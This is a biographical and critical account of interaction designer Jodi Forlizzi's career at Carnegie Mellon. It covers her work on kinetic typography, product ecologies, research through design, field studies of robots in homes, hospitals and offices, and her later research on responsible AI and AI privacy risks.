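# Jodi Forlizzi: interaction designer and researcher at Carnegie Mellon University

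## From illustration to a doctorate in interaction design, 1985–2007

Jodi Forlizzi is an interaction designer who trained as an illustrator and has spent most of her career in a school of computer science. She joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2000 and now holds a Herbert A. Simon professorship there. In that time she has argued for design as a way of doing research, studied robots among people, directed her department and worked with labor unions on AI in the workplace. She now studies the ethical effects of AI in front-line services such as healthcare and hospitality, according to the *Biographical Information* on her website. Her career is of interest partly because it follows a change in her field. Designers of computer systems used to picture one person using one machine, and in much of her work Forlizzi considers the other people present.

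That field is human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computing systems and how those systems should be designed. In the related craft of interaction design, designers decide how a product or system looks and how it behaves when people use it, such as what a thermostat does when someone turns the dial.

At Carnegie Mellon the two meet in the Human-Computer Interaction Institute (HCII), a department the university set up within its School of Computer Science in 1994. The HCII hires from computer science, design, cognitive science and social psychology, and it was the first to offer a PhD in HCI, according to the university's announcement *Forlizzi Named Director of Human-Computer Interaction Institute* (Spice, 2017).

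### Training and early jobs

Forlizzi's first degree was a Bachelor of Fine Arts in illustration from the Philadelphia College of Art, which later became part of the University of the Arts, so some biographies give a different name for the school. Some web profiles also credit her with a degree in computer science, but her *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists no such degree.

She then worked as a designer in Philadelphia. From 1985 to 1995 she was an information designer at the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school. Information designers arrange text, diagrams and data so that readers can follow them. In 1986 she also founded Inks Creative Services, a design and photography firm that she co-owned and ran until 1996.

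Forlizzi moved into computing through design school. She took a Master of Design in interaction design at Carnegie Mellon in 1997, and in the last two years of the degree she worked at the university's Novum Design Center on research funded by Intel and Microsoft. Her advisers were the design theorist Richard Buchanan and Suguru Ishizaki, who had come from the Visible Language Workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a group that treated text on a screen as a new design material. *GeoSpace* (Lokuge and Ishizaki, 1995) describes a map display he helped build there, which revealed more information step by step as the user asked for it. Forlizzi called her master's thesis *Designing for Experience*, and she kept using the word "experience" in her work for the next ten years.

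In 1998 and 1999 she worked in Chicago as a project manager for E-Lab, a company that did research for new products. She oversaw research and design planning and wrote business proposals. The job gave her practice in studying users before anyone had decided what to build.

### Text that moves

Forlizzi's first HCI research was on kinetic typography, text that moves or changes over time. The 1997 program for CHI, the field's main conference, lists a paper on it by Shannon Ford, Forlizzi and Ishizaki under *Late-Breaking/Short Demonstrations*. Ford was a fellow master's student.

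A report on a later Carnegie Mellon project, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, traces the idea to Saul Bass's opening credits for Hitchcock's *North by Northwest*, where the moving names set a mood before the story began. The idea also has roots in the psychology of reading. Rapid serial visual presentation shows one word at a time in a fixed spot, so even a very small screen can display a long text at a readable size. At MIT, *Temporal Typography* (Wong, 1996) had proposed treating such effects as an extension of written language, with a scheme for describing them precisely. Wong belonged to Ishizaki's old group, so Ishizaki probably brought some of this thinking to Pittsburgh.

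Writing loses most of what a voice adds to words, and kinetic typography is meant to restore some of it. Dan Boyarski, who published a study of screen fonts with Forlizzi and others in 1998, describes how a student learns to do this in *Designing with Time*. The student reads a quotation aloud repeatedly until he says it with feeling. Boyarski then breaks the reading into parts: three words at a slow, normal pace, a pause of two beats, one very loud word, another two beats, and the rest as quietly as the start. The student then has to give the text on the screen the same timing and emphasis.

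Forlizzi's group tested whether strangers could recognize the emotion that moving text was meant to convey. In *Using kinetic typography to convey emotion in text-based interpersonal communication*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2006) started from the limits of emoticons in instant messages, which can mark an emotion but not its intensity or the writer's tone of voice. Three designers prepared 24 moving texts to express four emotions, and 66 people rated them. The ratings were quite consistent, which supports having designers prepare a stock of effects for ordinary users to pick from when they write messages. The result was preliminary, as the team said, because only three designers took part.

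Readers can also recognize an emotion in text without being moved by it. *Affective Typography*, a later MIT project, used AI to detect rhythm and sentiment in recorded speech and turn them into type styles. In a study with 140 participants, the styled text produced no statistically significant gain in readers' empathy with personal stories, although participants preferred color as a way of showing emotion.

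### A framework for user experience

By the end of the 1990s, design firms and internet consultancies were using "user experience" as a selling phrase, and people often used it as another word for usability. Forlizzi and Ford, who was by then at a Chicago consultancy, tried to give the term a definite meaning in *The Building Blocks of Experience* (2000). They drew on their master's theses, user research they had done for design projects, and a workshop they ran at a usability conference in 1999.

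They begin by separating three uses of the word "experience". On its own, it means the constant stream of conscious life. "An experience", a phrase they take from the philosopher John Dewey, has a beginning and an end and changes the person who has it. "Experience as story" is what people make of an event when they remember it and tell someone else. The user, the product and the context of use shape all three. People carrying laptops and bags at a conference coffee break need a plain mug that holds coffee, while a bright hand-thrown mug adds to the mood at a coffeehouse poetry reading.

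The core of the framework is a set of four categories for what goes on when someone uses a product:

- *Sub-consciousness* covers use that takes no thought, because the person has practiced it or because the product makes its use obvious.
- *Cognition* covers use that demands attention, as with an unfamiliar or confusing product.
- *Narrative* covers experience that has taken a fixed form, either in the user's head or in the product, whose features suggest a way of using it.
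- *Storytelling* covers the personal account, in which someone picks out what mattered and passes it on.

Forlizzi and Ford argue that designers learn most from the shifts between categories. Making coffee in the morning, for example, becomes automatic with repetition, moving from cognition to sub-consciousness. For a designer, that shift is usually a sign that people can learn a product easily. But if a half-asleep person puts the milk on the stove and the coffee in the refrigerator, they have to think about the routine again. If the product is at fault, this shift back to cognition shows the designer where it fails to match the user's expectations. It can also mean that the user is learning or inventing. Owners of early bread machines stopped them halfway and used the dough for pizza and pasta, which the designers had not foreseen, and manufacturers later built machines that make pasta.

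Forlizzi and Ford wrote that a designer can shape a situation but not dictate what people will get out of it. In one of their anecdotes, a man came across a Mexican hot-chocolate stirrer in the workroom of a friend who was a weaver and, because of the setting, took it for part of her loom.

The framework is a handy vocabulary that gave design teams a way to talk about more than ease of use, but it was thin as a theory. Its support came from everyday examples and from project work that the article mentions but does not report in detail, and it offered no measure for deciding which category a moment belongs to. "Narrative" is also an awkward category because it covers both a person's belief and an object's features. The authors called the framework "initial" and said they had only begun to test it.

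### A professor and a doctoral student

In January 2000 Forlizzi became an assistant professor with a joint appointment in the HCII and Carnegie Mellon's School of Design. She had a master's degree but no doctorate. She earned her PhD in 2007 while on the faculty and became an associate professor that July.

Spice calls the doctorate "self-defined." It was a course of study in design and HCI put together for Forlizzi alone, at a university that already had a standard HCI program. Her advisers were both social scientists. Sara Kiesler, a social psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, had already published with her on robots and on interruptions at work. Pamela Hinds, of Stanford University, studied how technology affects people who work together. The thesis shows their influence in its attention to groups.

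From 2000, Forlizzi and her colleagues wrote about technology for older people, including the social and emotional side of eldercare. A 2004 article on assistive robots already had "an ecology of elders" in its title. An aid for an older person living at home is hard to design by considering only one user and one product, because relatives and visiting carers may handle it too, and it has to fit into existing rooms and habits.

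### The product ecology

Forlizzi generalized this problem in her thesis, *Product Ecologies: Understanding the Context of Use Surrounding Products*. She explained the idea for other researchers in *The Product Ecology* (2008), an article in the *International Journal of Design*. A product ecology is a product together with everything around it that shapes its use. At the center is the product, with its function, looks, and symbolic, emotional and social meaning. Around it are the other products people use with it or instead of it; the people themselves, with their attitudes, roles and relationships; and the place, with its physical layout, norms and routines. The outermost part is the wider social and cultural setting of the people who use the product, and possibly of those who make it.

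She adapted the idea from social ecology theory, which treats human behavior as an adaptation to surroundings. Her example is a family that owns a Dyson vacuum cleaner. The wife likes it for the weekly cleaning but finds it too big for small spills. The husband admires the engineering and belongs to an online group of Dyson owners. For quick jobs, the family uses a Swiffer duster or a handheld Dustbuster. They all value a home free of allergens, which is one reason they bought the Dyson. If somebody sprains an ankle, the vacuum may go unused, a spouse may take over, or the family may hire a cleaning service.

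A conventional usability test would check whether one of these people could work the machine. It could reveal a badly placed switch, but it would be unlikely to show why the Dyson stays in the closet on weekdays, or that the husband and wife in effect own two different products. The product ecology adds this kind of finding to the study of a single user with a single product, and it matters most for things that people share.

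The framework helps researchers choose methods. Forlizzi uses the example of religious products for the home, such as bibles, altars and broadcast services. A researcher might use interviews and diaries to learn about individuals and their private rituals, and these might suggest a cell phone that reminds its owner to pray. Observing a group could then show that the reminder fails for the family as a whole, because many children are not allowed to take phones into the classroom. For questions about place, she recommends repeated observation, since a guest in the house may have different religious needs from the family.

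The approach has two requirements. The fieldwork must continue over a long period and include several people who use the same product. The researcher must also introduce something new into the setting, either a prototype or a finished product, and observe what changes. Forlizzi had done both in a year-long study of families who received either a Roomba robotic vacuum or an ordinary upright one.

Forlizzi's approach takes more time than Contextual Design, a method that companies had used since the 1980s. Practitioners of Contextual Design follow set procedures to find what users have in common, usually after meeting each user once. Forlizzi studied how people who use the same thing differ, and how those differences develop. Her approach is also more expensive, and a company with a launch date to meet may well prefer the faster method.

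The framework's first assumption, that every individual product has its own ecology, raises a harder problem. If two neighbors' vacuum cleaners have different ecologies, it is not obvious what a manufacturer can learn from studying one of them. Forlizzi answered that patterns emerge when researchers compare many people's accounts, and that design theories should describe the conditions for change but need not predict behavior. She placed her framework among "nascent" theories, which raise questions about what researchers observe but do not yet explain it. She intentionally left a great deal to the designer's judgment. She worried that designers were borrowing methods from anthropology as recipes, without the theory behind them.

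The idea later expanded to cover more than single objects. An essay from the design firm Dubberly credits Forlizzi and the designer John Rheinfrank with the term "product-service ecologies" and illustrates it with the iPod. Samsung sold standalone music players, whereas Apple sold a player that worked with its software, networked applications and a supply of music.

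## Design as research, and robots among people, 2000–2016

While Forlizzi was developing the product ecology, she was also trying to answer whether making something new could count as research, a question that affected every designer in an HCI department. Reviewers at CHI could judge an engineer's system by how much better it performed and a psychologist's experiment by its statistics, but they had no similar way to judge a design. Designers could publish by proposing a new design method or borrowing the methods of another discipline, but the designed object did not count for much by itself.

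She took up the problem with her Carnegie Mellon colleagues John Zimmerman and Shelley Evenson. In 2004 they held a workshop for 22 people at CHI in Vienna. They also interviewed six leading interaction designers and nine leading HCI researchers, each researcher together with one of their graduate students. The researchers mostly thought of designers as the people who make software and devices look good, and they had no concrete idea of what a design researcher does. They often answered that designers would have to work that out for themselves. The designers could explain what they brought to a product team, but they were also unprepared for questions about research.

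Zimmerman, Forlizzi and Evenson presented *Research Through Design as a Method for Interaction Design Research in HCI* at CHI in 2007. In a 2008 article for design scholars, *Crafting a Place for Interaction Design Research in HCI*, they again traced the tension over design's role to the lack of an agreed model of what a designer contributes to research.

### How research through design works

The phrase "research through design" comes from a 1993 paper by Christopher Frayling for the Royal College of Art in London. It means producing knowledge by making and studying new designed things. Zimmerman and his co-authors turned it into a procedure for HCI, for tackling what the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber had called "wicked problems". The people involved in such a problem see the situation so differently that nobody can model it accurately, so an engineer has no fixed specification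 to work from.

One of their examples is technology to help old people stay in their homes. Adult children often want their parents to move somewhere safer. The parents want to stay, even if they become very isolated, because much of their identity is tied to the house. A team could build an excellent fall detector and take the children's side without noticing.

Designers using the method begin by gathering theories of how people act from behavioral scientists, information about what the technology can do from engineers, and descriptions of how people live at present from anthropologists and field researchers. They then come up with many possible solutions, build some of them, criticize the results and build again, revising their idea of the problem as they go. They should end with a definite statement of the problem, a description of the better situation they are aiming for (the "preferred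 state"), and the models, prototypes or products they made, with a record of how they made them.

The results are meant to help engineers learn what might be worth building, show behavioral scientists where their theories have gaps, and let working designers see an idea in an object without searching for it in a journal. Zimmerman and colleagues illustrate this with an Apple project. To keep people from getting lost in a multimedia database, the design team added guides, shown as figures in historical costume. When they tested the guides, they unexpectedly found that people stopped treating the text as a neutral encyclopedia and took it as the guide's personal opinion. The finding helped prompt new research on how people respond to characters on a screen.

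The design theorist Nigel Cross had already said that he could not accept normal works of practice as research. The 2007 paper distinguishes design research from a designer's ordinary job in two ways. Researchers set out to produce knowledge and may ignore concerns that a company cannot, such as manufacturing costs or how a product fits into an existing line. They must also invent something significant, while a commercial designer may only need to refine an existing product.

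### Four criteria and a snack robot

The paper proposes four criteria for reviewers. *Process* concerns how carefully the designers worked and why they chose their methods. They must describe the work in enough detail for someone else to follow the same steps, though that person need not arrive at the same design. *Invention* requires a new combination of ideas and technology, which the designers must compare with earlier work. *Relevance* takes the place of validity in science. The designers must explain what preferred state they are after and why others should prefer it too. Without this, the authors warn, a project looks like "a self-indulgent, personal exploration". *Extensibility* means that other people can build on the result by reusing either the process or the knowledge in the finished object.

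The paper's Xerox copier example shows the criterion of extensibility most clearly. In the early 1980s, an office copier usually had a "key operator", a trained person who ran and repaired it. The design firm FitchRichardsonSmith developed a machine that any office worker could walk up to and use. Green marked the places to start, such as the copy button, and blue marked where to handle paper. The firm wrote down its reasons, but designers at other companies could also learn the rules by looking at the machine. The example is awkward for the rest of the paper's argument, though, because Xerox was a client paying for work on a commercial product. All three of the paper's examples came from companies, so the line between research and practice is less clear in them than in the paper's definitions.

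Forlizzi designed the robot Snackbot and its delivery service with Min Kyung Lee, Sara Kiesler and the roboticist Paul Rybski. Snackbot was four and a half feet tall, with wheels, a moving head and a mouth made of lights, and it carried snacks around an office floor at the university. *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2012) describes the design and a field study.

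The project does well on process. The team surveyed employees the year before and learned that they would value deliveries of fresh, healthy food. They tested the robot's form repeatedly because they wanted it to look friendly without looking smarter than it was. To design its conversations, they watched a hot dog vendor serve his regular customers. He recognized each customer, greeted them, chatted briefly, handed over the food and said goodbye, and the robot's scripts follow the same order.

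The team's invention was to combine a laser scanner and speech software that anyone could buy with an ordering website, months of scripted small talk and a set of excuses for when things went wrong. Other researchers could reuse the scripts and excuses, but they would have to replace the human operator who chose the robot's lines from a laptop.

The project is weakest on relevance. The survey supports offering snacks but does not show why a robot should deliver them when a bowl of fruit in the kitchen would be cheaper. The team argued that the same kind of delivery might help in hospitals and warehouses and for people with limited mobility. That is a reasonable case for building the robot, but it rests on possible benefits elsewhere. The relevance criterion is useful here because a reviewer applying it would ask for the missing argument, while one testing only whether the robot worked would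 not.

### Can anyone standardize it?

Zimmerman and Forlizzi soon looked beyond a checklist for reviewers, and in *The Role of Design Artifacts in Design Theory Construction* (2008) they considered how designed objects could help build theory. Two years later they wrote *An Analysis and Critique of Research through Design* with Erik Stolterman, a theorist of design practice. The paper was partly a criticism of their own research community. The three saw a need to develop research through design into a proper methodology that could yield "relevant and rigorous theory", and they called on the community to write down protocols and guidelines. In 2011 Forlizzi took part in a CHI panel on quality control, whose members complained that the field had no clear expectations for good design research.

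The best-known reply came from William Gaver of Goldsmiths, University of London, who had been doing research through design for years. In *What Should We Expect From Research Through Design?* (2012), he had some sympathy with the wish for standards but feared that designers would police one another and lose their freedom to challenge accepted ideas.

Part of his argument is that a typical design theory does not meet the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that scientific theories be open to refutation. Such a theory has the form "designing for playfulness can lead to good products". Playfulness will not always do so, because too many other decisions affect the outcome, so the theory can only be that it sometimes works. No number of failures can refute that claim, since the next attempt might succeed.

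Controlled experiments do not solve this problem. To test the claim that ambiguous products make people think harder about what the products mean, a researcher could make a clear product vague and compare the two versions. But a good designer would never work that way, and would instead adjust the materials, the form and everything else to support the ambiguity. The two products would then differ in too many ways to compare. Gaver concluded that theory from design is bound to be "provisional, contingent, and aspirational". He did not consider it worthless, and, following another philosopher of science, Imre Lakatos, he proposed judging it by whether it leads to new and interesting designs.

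Gaver also questioned whether designers needed to agree. Two incompatible accounts in physics cannot both be right because they describe the same world, whereas designers add things to the world. After Apple released the iPad, for example, anybody designing a tablet could imitate it, extend it or react against it. Gaver thought variety might be the field's natural condition, though he acknowledged that the field might just be young, or that its members might already agree on more than they noticed.

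Gaver recommended the annotated portfolio in place of general theory. An annotated portfolio is a collection of related designs with short comments on what connects them and how they differ. His example is Dieter Rams, who designed stereos, kitchenware and razors for the German company Braun and summed up his approach in ten brief principles. A student can learn very little from the principle "Good design is unobtrusive" before seeing Rams's products. Gaver developed the idea of annotated portfolios with John Bowers. In *The Logic of Annotated Portfolios*, Bowers (2012) discussed the "disciplinary anxieties" that research through design had caused in HCI.

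The two sides agreed on more than their exchange suggests. The 2007 paper had said that two designers given the same problem would not make the same thing, and it presented its model as one of many. Stolterman, who co-wrote the 2010 call for a formal approach, had also supplied one of Gaver's main ideas, that design is concerned with the "ultimate particular", the single finished thing. Gaver also listed Forlizzi's product ecology among the useful kinds of theory, noting that it avoids prescribing methods.

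Gaver has the better argument about theory, and nobody in the exchange shows how to test a general claim about design without spoiling the design. But a portfolio does not solve the problem Forlizzi and her colleagues began with. Reviewers still have to decide which papers to accept, and the four criteria help them more than the advice to value variety does. Formal theory developed slowly, and the Interaction Design Foundation's later encyclopedia chapter *research through design* describes explicit theory as still "in its formative stage" in the late 2010s. Forlizzi regards the larger argument as won. When the Design Research Society made her a fellow, she said she had helped establish design research as legitimate and as important as scientific research, though different from it, according to the society's *Congratulations to Newest DRS Fellow, Dr Jodi Forlizzi* (2022).

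Forlizzi continued to work with Zimmerman after the debate. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists joint papers from 2007 to 2025, including a 2014 handbook chapter on the rise of research through design. Much of their work concerns products that do not exist yet. With William Odom, they wrote about "user enactments", in which people (in this case teenagers) act out scenes with an imagined technology so that designers can learn how they might feel about it before anyone builds it. Other joint papers are about how people's memories of a product change over time, and about families whose members are often apart.

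### The Roomba at home

In her robot studies from these years, as in her work on the product ecology, Forlizzi put a machine among people who already had their own habits and watched what happened to those habits. The Roomba, a disk-shaped vacuum cleaner that moves by itself, was a good subject because it was one of the first consumer robots to do real housework. Its maker, iRobot, had sold a little over two million.

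In *How robotic products become social products*, Forlizzi (2007) studied six families in Pittsburgh and Harrisburg. She first found out who cleaned the floors in each home, when, and with what. Then she gave each family either a Roomba or a Hoover Flair, a light upright vacuum. She followed up after one, three, six and twelve months, and the families kept diaries and took photographs. The families with the Flair were needed for comparison because any new appliance might make people clean more for a while.

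The Flair did not change anyone's routine, but the Roomba led more men and younger people to clean, often in pairs. Older women gave up fixed cleaning times and cleaned when it suited them. Some people began keeping clutter off the floor so that the robot could get under the furniture. In one home, a 13-year-old girl gradually took over the Roomba and moved it into her bedroom. Her mother reported that the girl was cleaning the room every week without nagging for the first time. These details come from *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*, an account for the National Science Foundation, which sponsored the work. The following year, Forlizzi reported that two households had stopped using the vacuums they already had and that some families had lent their Roomba to neighbors.

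Some people talked to the robot or gave it a name. A woman who called hers Manuel said it was doing a person's work and seemed to have a little intelligence. The families did not necessarily think it cleaned well. One household, in an older home full of fringed rugs, decided the robot was not meant for a house like theirs. They came to enjoy being the first on the block to own one.

Since the two machines cleaned about equally well, Forlizzi thought that the Roomba's ability to work by itself probably explained the difference. That is plausible, but the Roomba was also much more of a novelty, and six families are too few to separate the two explanations. She presented the study as a source of themes for later research and did not claim that other families would behave the same way. For designers, the main lesson is that measuring only how much dust each machine picked up would have missed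 the change in how families divided the housework.

### A delivery robot at the hospital

Forlizzi next worked with Bilge Mutlu, who was then at the HCII, to study a hospital robot called the TUG. Made by Aethon, the box-like machine carried supplies such as drugs and linen between units. It could navigate corridors, take elevators and announce its arrival. Hospital staff had less choice about the robot than the families in the Roomba study, who could put theirs in a closet if they disliked it.

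In *Robots in organizations* (2008), Mutlu and Forlizzi report an ethnographic study of how staff at one hospital responded to a robot during their normal work. Staff on the post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, made the robot part of their work and social life, while staff on the medical units resisted it.

The robot was the same, so the explanation had to lie in the units and their patients. Staff on the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions, and the robot could not detect when they were busy. It often got stuck in the crowded, cluttered corridors, and staff felt that it took more effort than it saved. In *A robot as a co-worker?*, a summary of the study, the health-innovation writer Pauline Boinot reports that emergencies were rarer on the post-natal units and staff had fewer tasks to juggle. Boinot adds that the support worker there did not have to move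 patients and so was always available to load the linen.

The blog post *How do people react to a robot colleague?* on Bakadesuyo reproduces staff remarks that show the contrast. One worker on the post-natal ward called the robot "my buddy", while people on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying.

Because the units differed in many ways at once, the study cannot show which difference mattered most. It does show that a pilot on one unit can mislead. A hospital that tried the robot only on a post-partum unit would have judged it a success and might have bought more for wards where it got in the way. The people who objected to the robot had practical reasons that an observer could see in the corridor, so it is hard to dismiss them as people who dislike technology. Forlizzi later drew on the case before US senators.

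### Snackbot and the people around it

If an employee was on the phone or in a meeting, the robot Snackbot promised to come back later. Forlizzi had worked on the problem of bad timing before. In 2005 she and Kiesler co-wrote, with others, a paper on using sensors to predict when a person could be interrupted. Kiesler, the social psychologist who had co-advised her doctorate, was interested in how technology changes groups, and Snackbot let them study this with a robot of their own.

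Most earlier experiments with sociable robots were held in laboratories, or in public places where researchers could not follow the same people over time. Nobody knew whether people would tire of a robot's small talk after a month. Lee and colleagues ran their service from February to June 2011 on one floor of a university building. Their 21 participants were mostly graduate students and staff from the computer science school, though about half could not program. Each could use the service for two months. They ordered on a website before noon, and the robot came on Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons.

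The robot could often drive itself, but an operator watched through its camera, steered when necessary and picked each line from a script. The speech recognition of the time could in principle have handled the scripts, but participants would have had to wear headsets. When no line fitted, the operator had the robot laugh or say that it had no idea. If it missed something, it blamed its "bad ears". After four deliveries, the robot began making personal remarks to half of the participants, for instance about how often they had ordered the same snack or how many times it had broken down in front of them.

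The participants placed 261 orders and met the robot nine times each on average, for a little over a minute at a time. They said the excitement wore off after two or three visits, and the robot then became part of their week. One employee heard it in the hallway during a meeting with the boss and ran out to be at their desk when it arrived. Another was sometimes too cranky to talk and wanted to grab the snack and leave, but felt bad and stayed to be polite. The robot reminded another employee of a former coworker who used to stop by to make sure people took a break. The people who heard personal remarks cooperated more with the robot and built a stronger rapport with it.

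The team had written the robot's lines mainly for conversations with one person at a time, but the more interesting results were its effects on the other people on the floor, which the team called "ripple effects". Employees became protective of the robot and copied one another's behavior toward it. Deliveries became occasions for a break or a small celebration. People also compared how the robot treated them, and some grew jealous. The personal remarks may have encouraged this, since a comment on somebody's healthy choices is easy to overhear in a shared office. Testing those remarks on one person at a time would have shown that people liked them but would not have revealed the jealousy.

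At the end, all but one of the participants said they liked the robot and the service. But the snacks were free, and Lee, who had helped design the service, conducted the interviews herself. Before the service began, the participants had expected something like a cart that would leave the food and go. The team never tried such a cart for comparison, as Forlizzi had tried the Flair, so it is hard to know how much of the effect came from the robot and how much from free food and a reason to stop work.

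## Directing the institute and turning to AI products, 2017–2025

Forlizzi became a full professor in July 2014. In November 2017 the School of Computer Science named her Charles M. Geschke Director of the HCII, the department she had joined almost eighteen years earlier. Geschke, a co-founder of Adobe, and his wife, Nancy, had endowed the post in 2012. By the time of her appointment, Forlizzi's research included educational games and services that adapt to people's needs.

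According to her CV, Forlizzi chaired the HCII's curriculum committee from 2017 and, while director, taught service design to classes of up to 57 students. Service designers plan a whole service, including its staff, customers, procedures and technology, which is roughly what the hospital with the TUG robot had needed. By spring 2021 she was teaching Design of AI Products and Services. She stepped down as director that November.

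### Campus climate and inclusion

During her term Forlizzi also co-chaired a university task force on campus climate. Her CV gives the dates as October 2018 to October 2019 in one place and 2017 to 2019 in another. The later start is more likely, because the CV also lists an August 2018 *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* article with a headline about the president creating a task force on campus culture after professors resigned. She does not list the task force's recommendations.

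In 2019 she became the computer science school's lead for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In June 2021, *Forlizzi Named Dean of Diversity, Equity and Inclusion for SCS* (Aupperlee, 2021) announced that Forlizzi had become the school's first associate dean for DEI. She called the job "a truly wicked problem", a term familiar from her work on design research. She proposed to start with small changes that might have large effects.

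Some of this had already begun. Under Forlizzi's lead, the school had started to document how it hired, reviewed and promoted people and how it chose award winners and committee members, and had brought its scattered outreach activities together. She had also led work on a plan to broaden participation in computing and on increasing the number of GEM fellowships, which support graduate students from underrepresented groups in science and engineering. As associate dean, she wanted to expand mentoring and continue the work of Carol Frieze, who had directed the programs Women@SCS and SCS4All and had just retired.

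Her CV also lists an online training course for the school and two grants that began in 2022, one from Google for more inclusive routes into robotics research and one from a center at Northeastern University for benchmarking. None of this shows whether the school's faculty and students changed, so it is hard to judge how much the work achieved. Forlizzi told Aupperlee that DEI work was slow and that any one action could take a long time to have an effect.

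The dates of the deanship are also inconsistent. Her CV lists the start as October 2020 in one place and October 2021 in another, with the announcement falling between the two, and gives the end as January 2025. Carnegie Mellon University's profile page, *Jodi Forlizzi*, still has "Professor and Associate Dean" at the top, but the biography on her website omits the deanship. Her present title is Herbert A. Simon Professor of Computer Science and Human-Computer Interaction. Some sources date that chair to 2022, but the CV's date of October 2021 is the better one, since the Design Research Society was already using the title in mid-January 2022.

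### Honors

Forlizzi's honors come from both computing and design. In 2014 she joined the CHI Academy of SIGCHI, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) group that runs the CHI conference. The academy honors significant, cumulative contributions to HCI. Eindhoven University of Technology gave her an honorary doctorate in design and artificial intelligence in 2019. In 2020 the ACM made her a Fellow, a rank reserved for members with outstanding achievements in computing. The Design Research Society, on whose executive committee she had served, made her a fellow in 2022. In 2024 SIGCHI gave her its Lifetime Research Award.

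### Responsible AI and the 2023 memo

From 2021 to 2024 Forlizzi was a faculty lead for responsible AI at Carnegie Mellon's Block Center for Technology and Society, which funds and publishes research on technology's social effects. The center houses a university-wide initiative meant to turn research into policy, train students and staff, and work with outside partners. She shared the role with Rayid Ghani, who helps governments and nonprofits build AI systems, and Hoda Heidari, who tries to translate fairness goals into measures software can use, according to the university's *Responsible AI Initiative at CMU*. In 2023 the center agreed to advise Pennsylvania's government on generative AI, according to the university's *CMU Artificial Intelligence Experts Brief Policymakers*.

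The initiative's main policy statement from these years is Carnegie Mellon University's *Toward AI Accountability* (2023), a five-page memo. Forlizzi is one of its fourteen co-authors, who also include Ghani, Heidari and Zimmerman. They are listed alphabetically, and the memo doesn't show which ideas were hers.

The authors argue that companies that regulate themselves tend to deal with harms only after they happen. They also argue that it is hard to hold anyone responsible, because even experts struggle to say why a trained model makes a particular error, and the fault may lie with the people who collected the data, built the model, bought the system or fitted it into an organization. They therefore want federal regulators to examine the development process as well as the finished product, and to look at the whole system in use. Agencies would require an impact assessment before anyone deployed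 a system. Above a certain level of risk, audits would be compulsory, with protection for trade secrets, and the government could publish ratings of companies' compliance.

Another proposal is to involve more people in designing AI systems, including in deciding what a system is for. One difficulty, which Heidari raised at the initiative's launch, is that developers often ask for advice from communities they have no relationship with, Technical.ly reported. The memo also calls for money to train auditors and suggests tying research grants to a commitment to help government agencies.

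The weakest proposal is to limit liability to harms from a system's intended use, as the developer defines that use. This would encourage developers to state clearly what their products are for, but it would also reward a company for defining the use narrowly and leaving its customers to bear the rest of the risk. The rule fits a program that scores loan applications better than it fits a general-purpose chatbot, which people use for almost anything.

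### Why designers struggled with machine learning

The memo called for giving people a say in what an AI system is for. Forlizzi had already spent several years studying how companies make that choice. In 2017 she, Zimmerman and colleagues published a survey of working designers about machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data. At the time, well before ChatGPT, most designers encountered machine learning in recommendations, predictions and speech recognition.

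*Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), which Forlizzi co-wrote, still cites that work for two difficulties: companies often bring in designers only after somebody else has decided what to make, and many designers find it hard to grasp what AI can do. Bringing designers in earlier solves only the first problem. Data scientists tend to propose things that customers do not want, while designers tend to propose things that nobody can build.

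Machine learning is hard to design with because its performance is uncertain. A designer who sketches an ordinary web form can be fairly sure a programmer can make it work. With a system that predicts which patients will fall ill, the team may not know how often it will be wrong until they have gathered the data and trained a model. By then the company has spent a lot of money and is reluctant to drop the idea.

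### What AI changes about privacy

A team that included Forlizzi interviewed 35 people who worked on AI products and found that they knew little about the privacy risks specific to AI and had little incentive to deal with them. The team then cataloged such risks in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which won a best paper award at CHI in 2024. The first author, Hao-Ping Lee, was a doctoral student of Forlizzi and the privacy researcher Sauvik Das.

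To find out what AI changes about privacy, the researchers started with a classification of privacy problems from before the recent advances in AI, published by the legal scholar Daniel Solove in 2006. They then took the 364 cases labeled as privacy issues in a public database of AI controversies kept by journalists. After removing those that did not involve AI or did not put users' privacy at risk, they had 310. They checked a random tenth of the cases without that label and found 11 more, for a total of 321. For each, two researchers decided whether AI had created the privacy risk, made it worse or left it much the same.

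AI had created or worsened the risk in 298 cases, or 92.8 percent. It created the risk of deepfake pornography, which depends on software that can produce a convincing fake. Surveillance is much older, but AI makes it worse by giving organizations a reason to collect more data. South Korea's justice ministry, for instance, tried to build a screening system from photos of more than 100 million foreign travelers, which would have been of little use without software to sort through them. But AI makes little difference to the risk when people upload their own videos so that a program can estimate a car's speed.

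The final list has 12 kinds of risk, one of which has no counterpart in Solove's classification. The researchers call it "phrenology/physiognomy", after the old practices of reading character from the skull and face. It covers software that claims to infer traits such as sexual orientation from a photograph. They also point out that the usual technical protections address only some of the 12. Federated learning, for example, lets a company train a model without gathering everyone's raw data in one place, but it doesn't stop someone from turning a woman's public photos into pornography.

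The list of risks is more reliable than the numbers. The 11 extra cases came from a sample of only 69, so the database probably holds about a hundred more privacy incidents that are not labeled as such. None of the 11 involved a new kind of risk, which suggests that the list is fairly complete. The 92.8 percent figure covers only incidents that journalists thought worth recording as AI controversies, so it does not show how many AI products make privacy worse.

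### Spotting a harmful idea before anyone builds it

In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried to help teams recognize a bad idea before they have a product, when a catalog of past harms is of limited use. A "mismatch" is a gap between how well an AI system must perform to be useful and safe and how well it is likely to perform in practice. For example, moderately good speech recognition is enough for a voicemail transcript, because the reader can guess the odd wrong word, but not for a court transcript, where the exact words matter.

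The team collected 774 cases. After merging near-duplicates and dropping deliberate misuse such as identity theft, they had 261 harms from incident databases and earlier research. Another 449 were case studies from industry, and about 64 were familiar applications such as Siri and fraud detection. Five researchers labeled each case with possible reasons for failure, wrote the reasons on sticky notes and sorted them in weekly meetings over a year.

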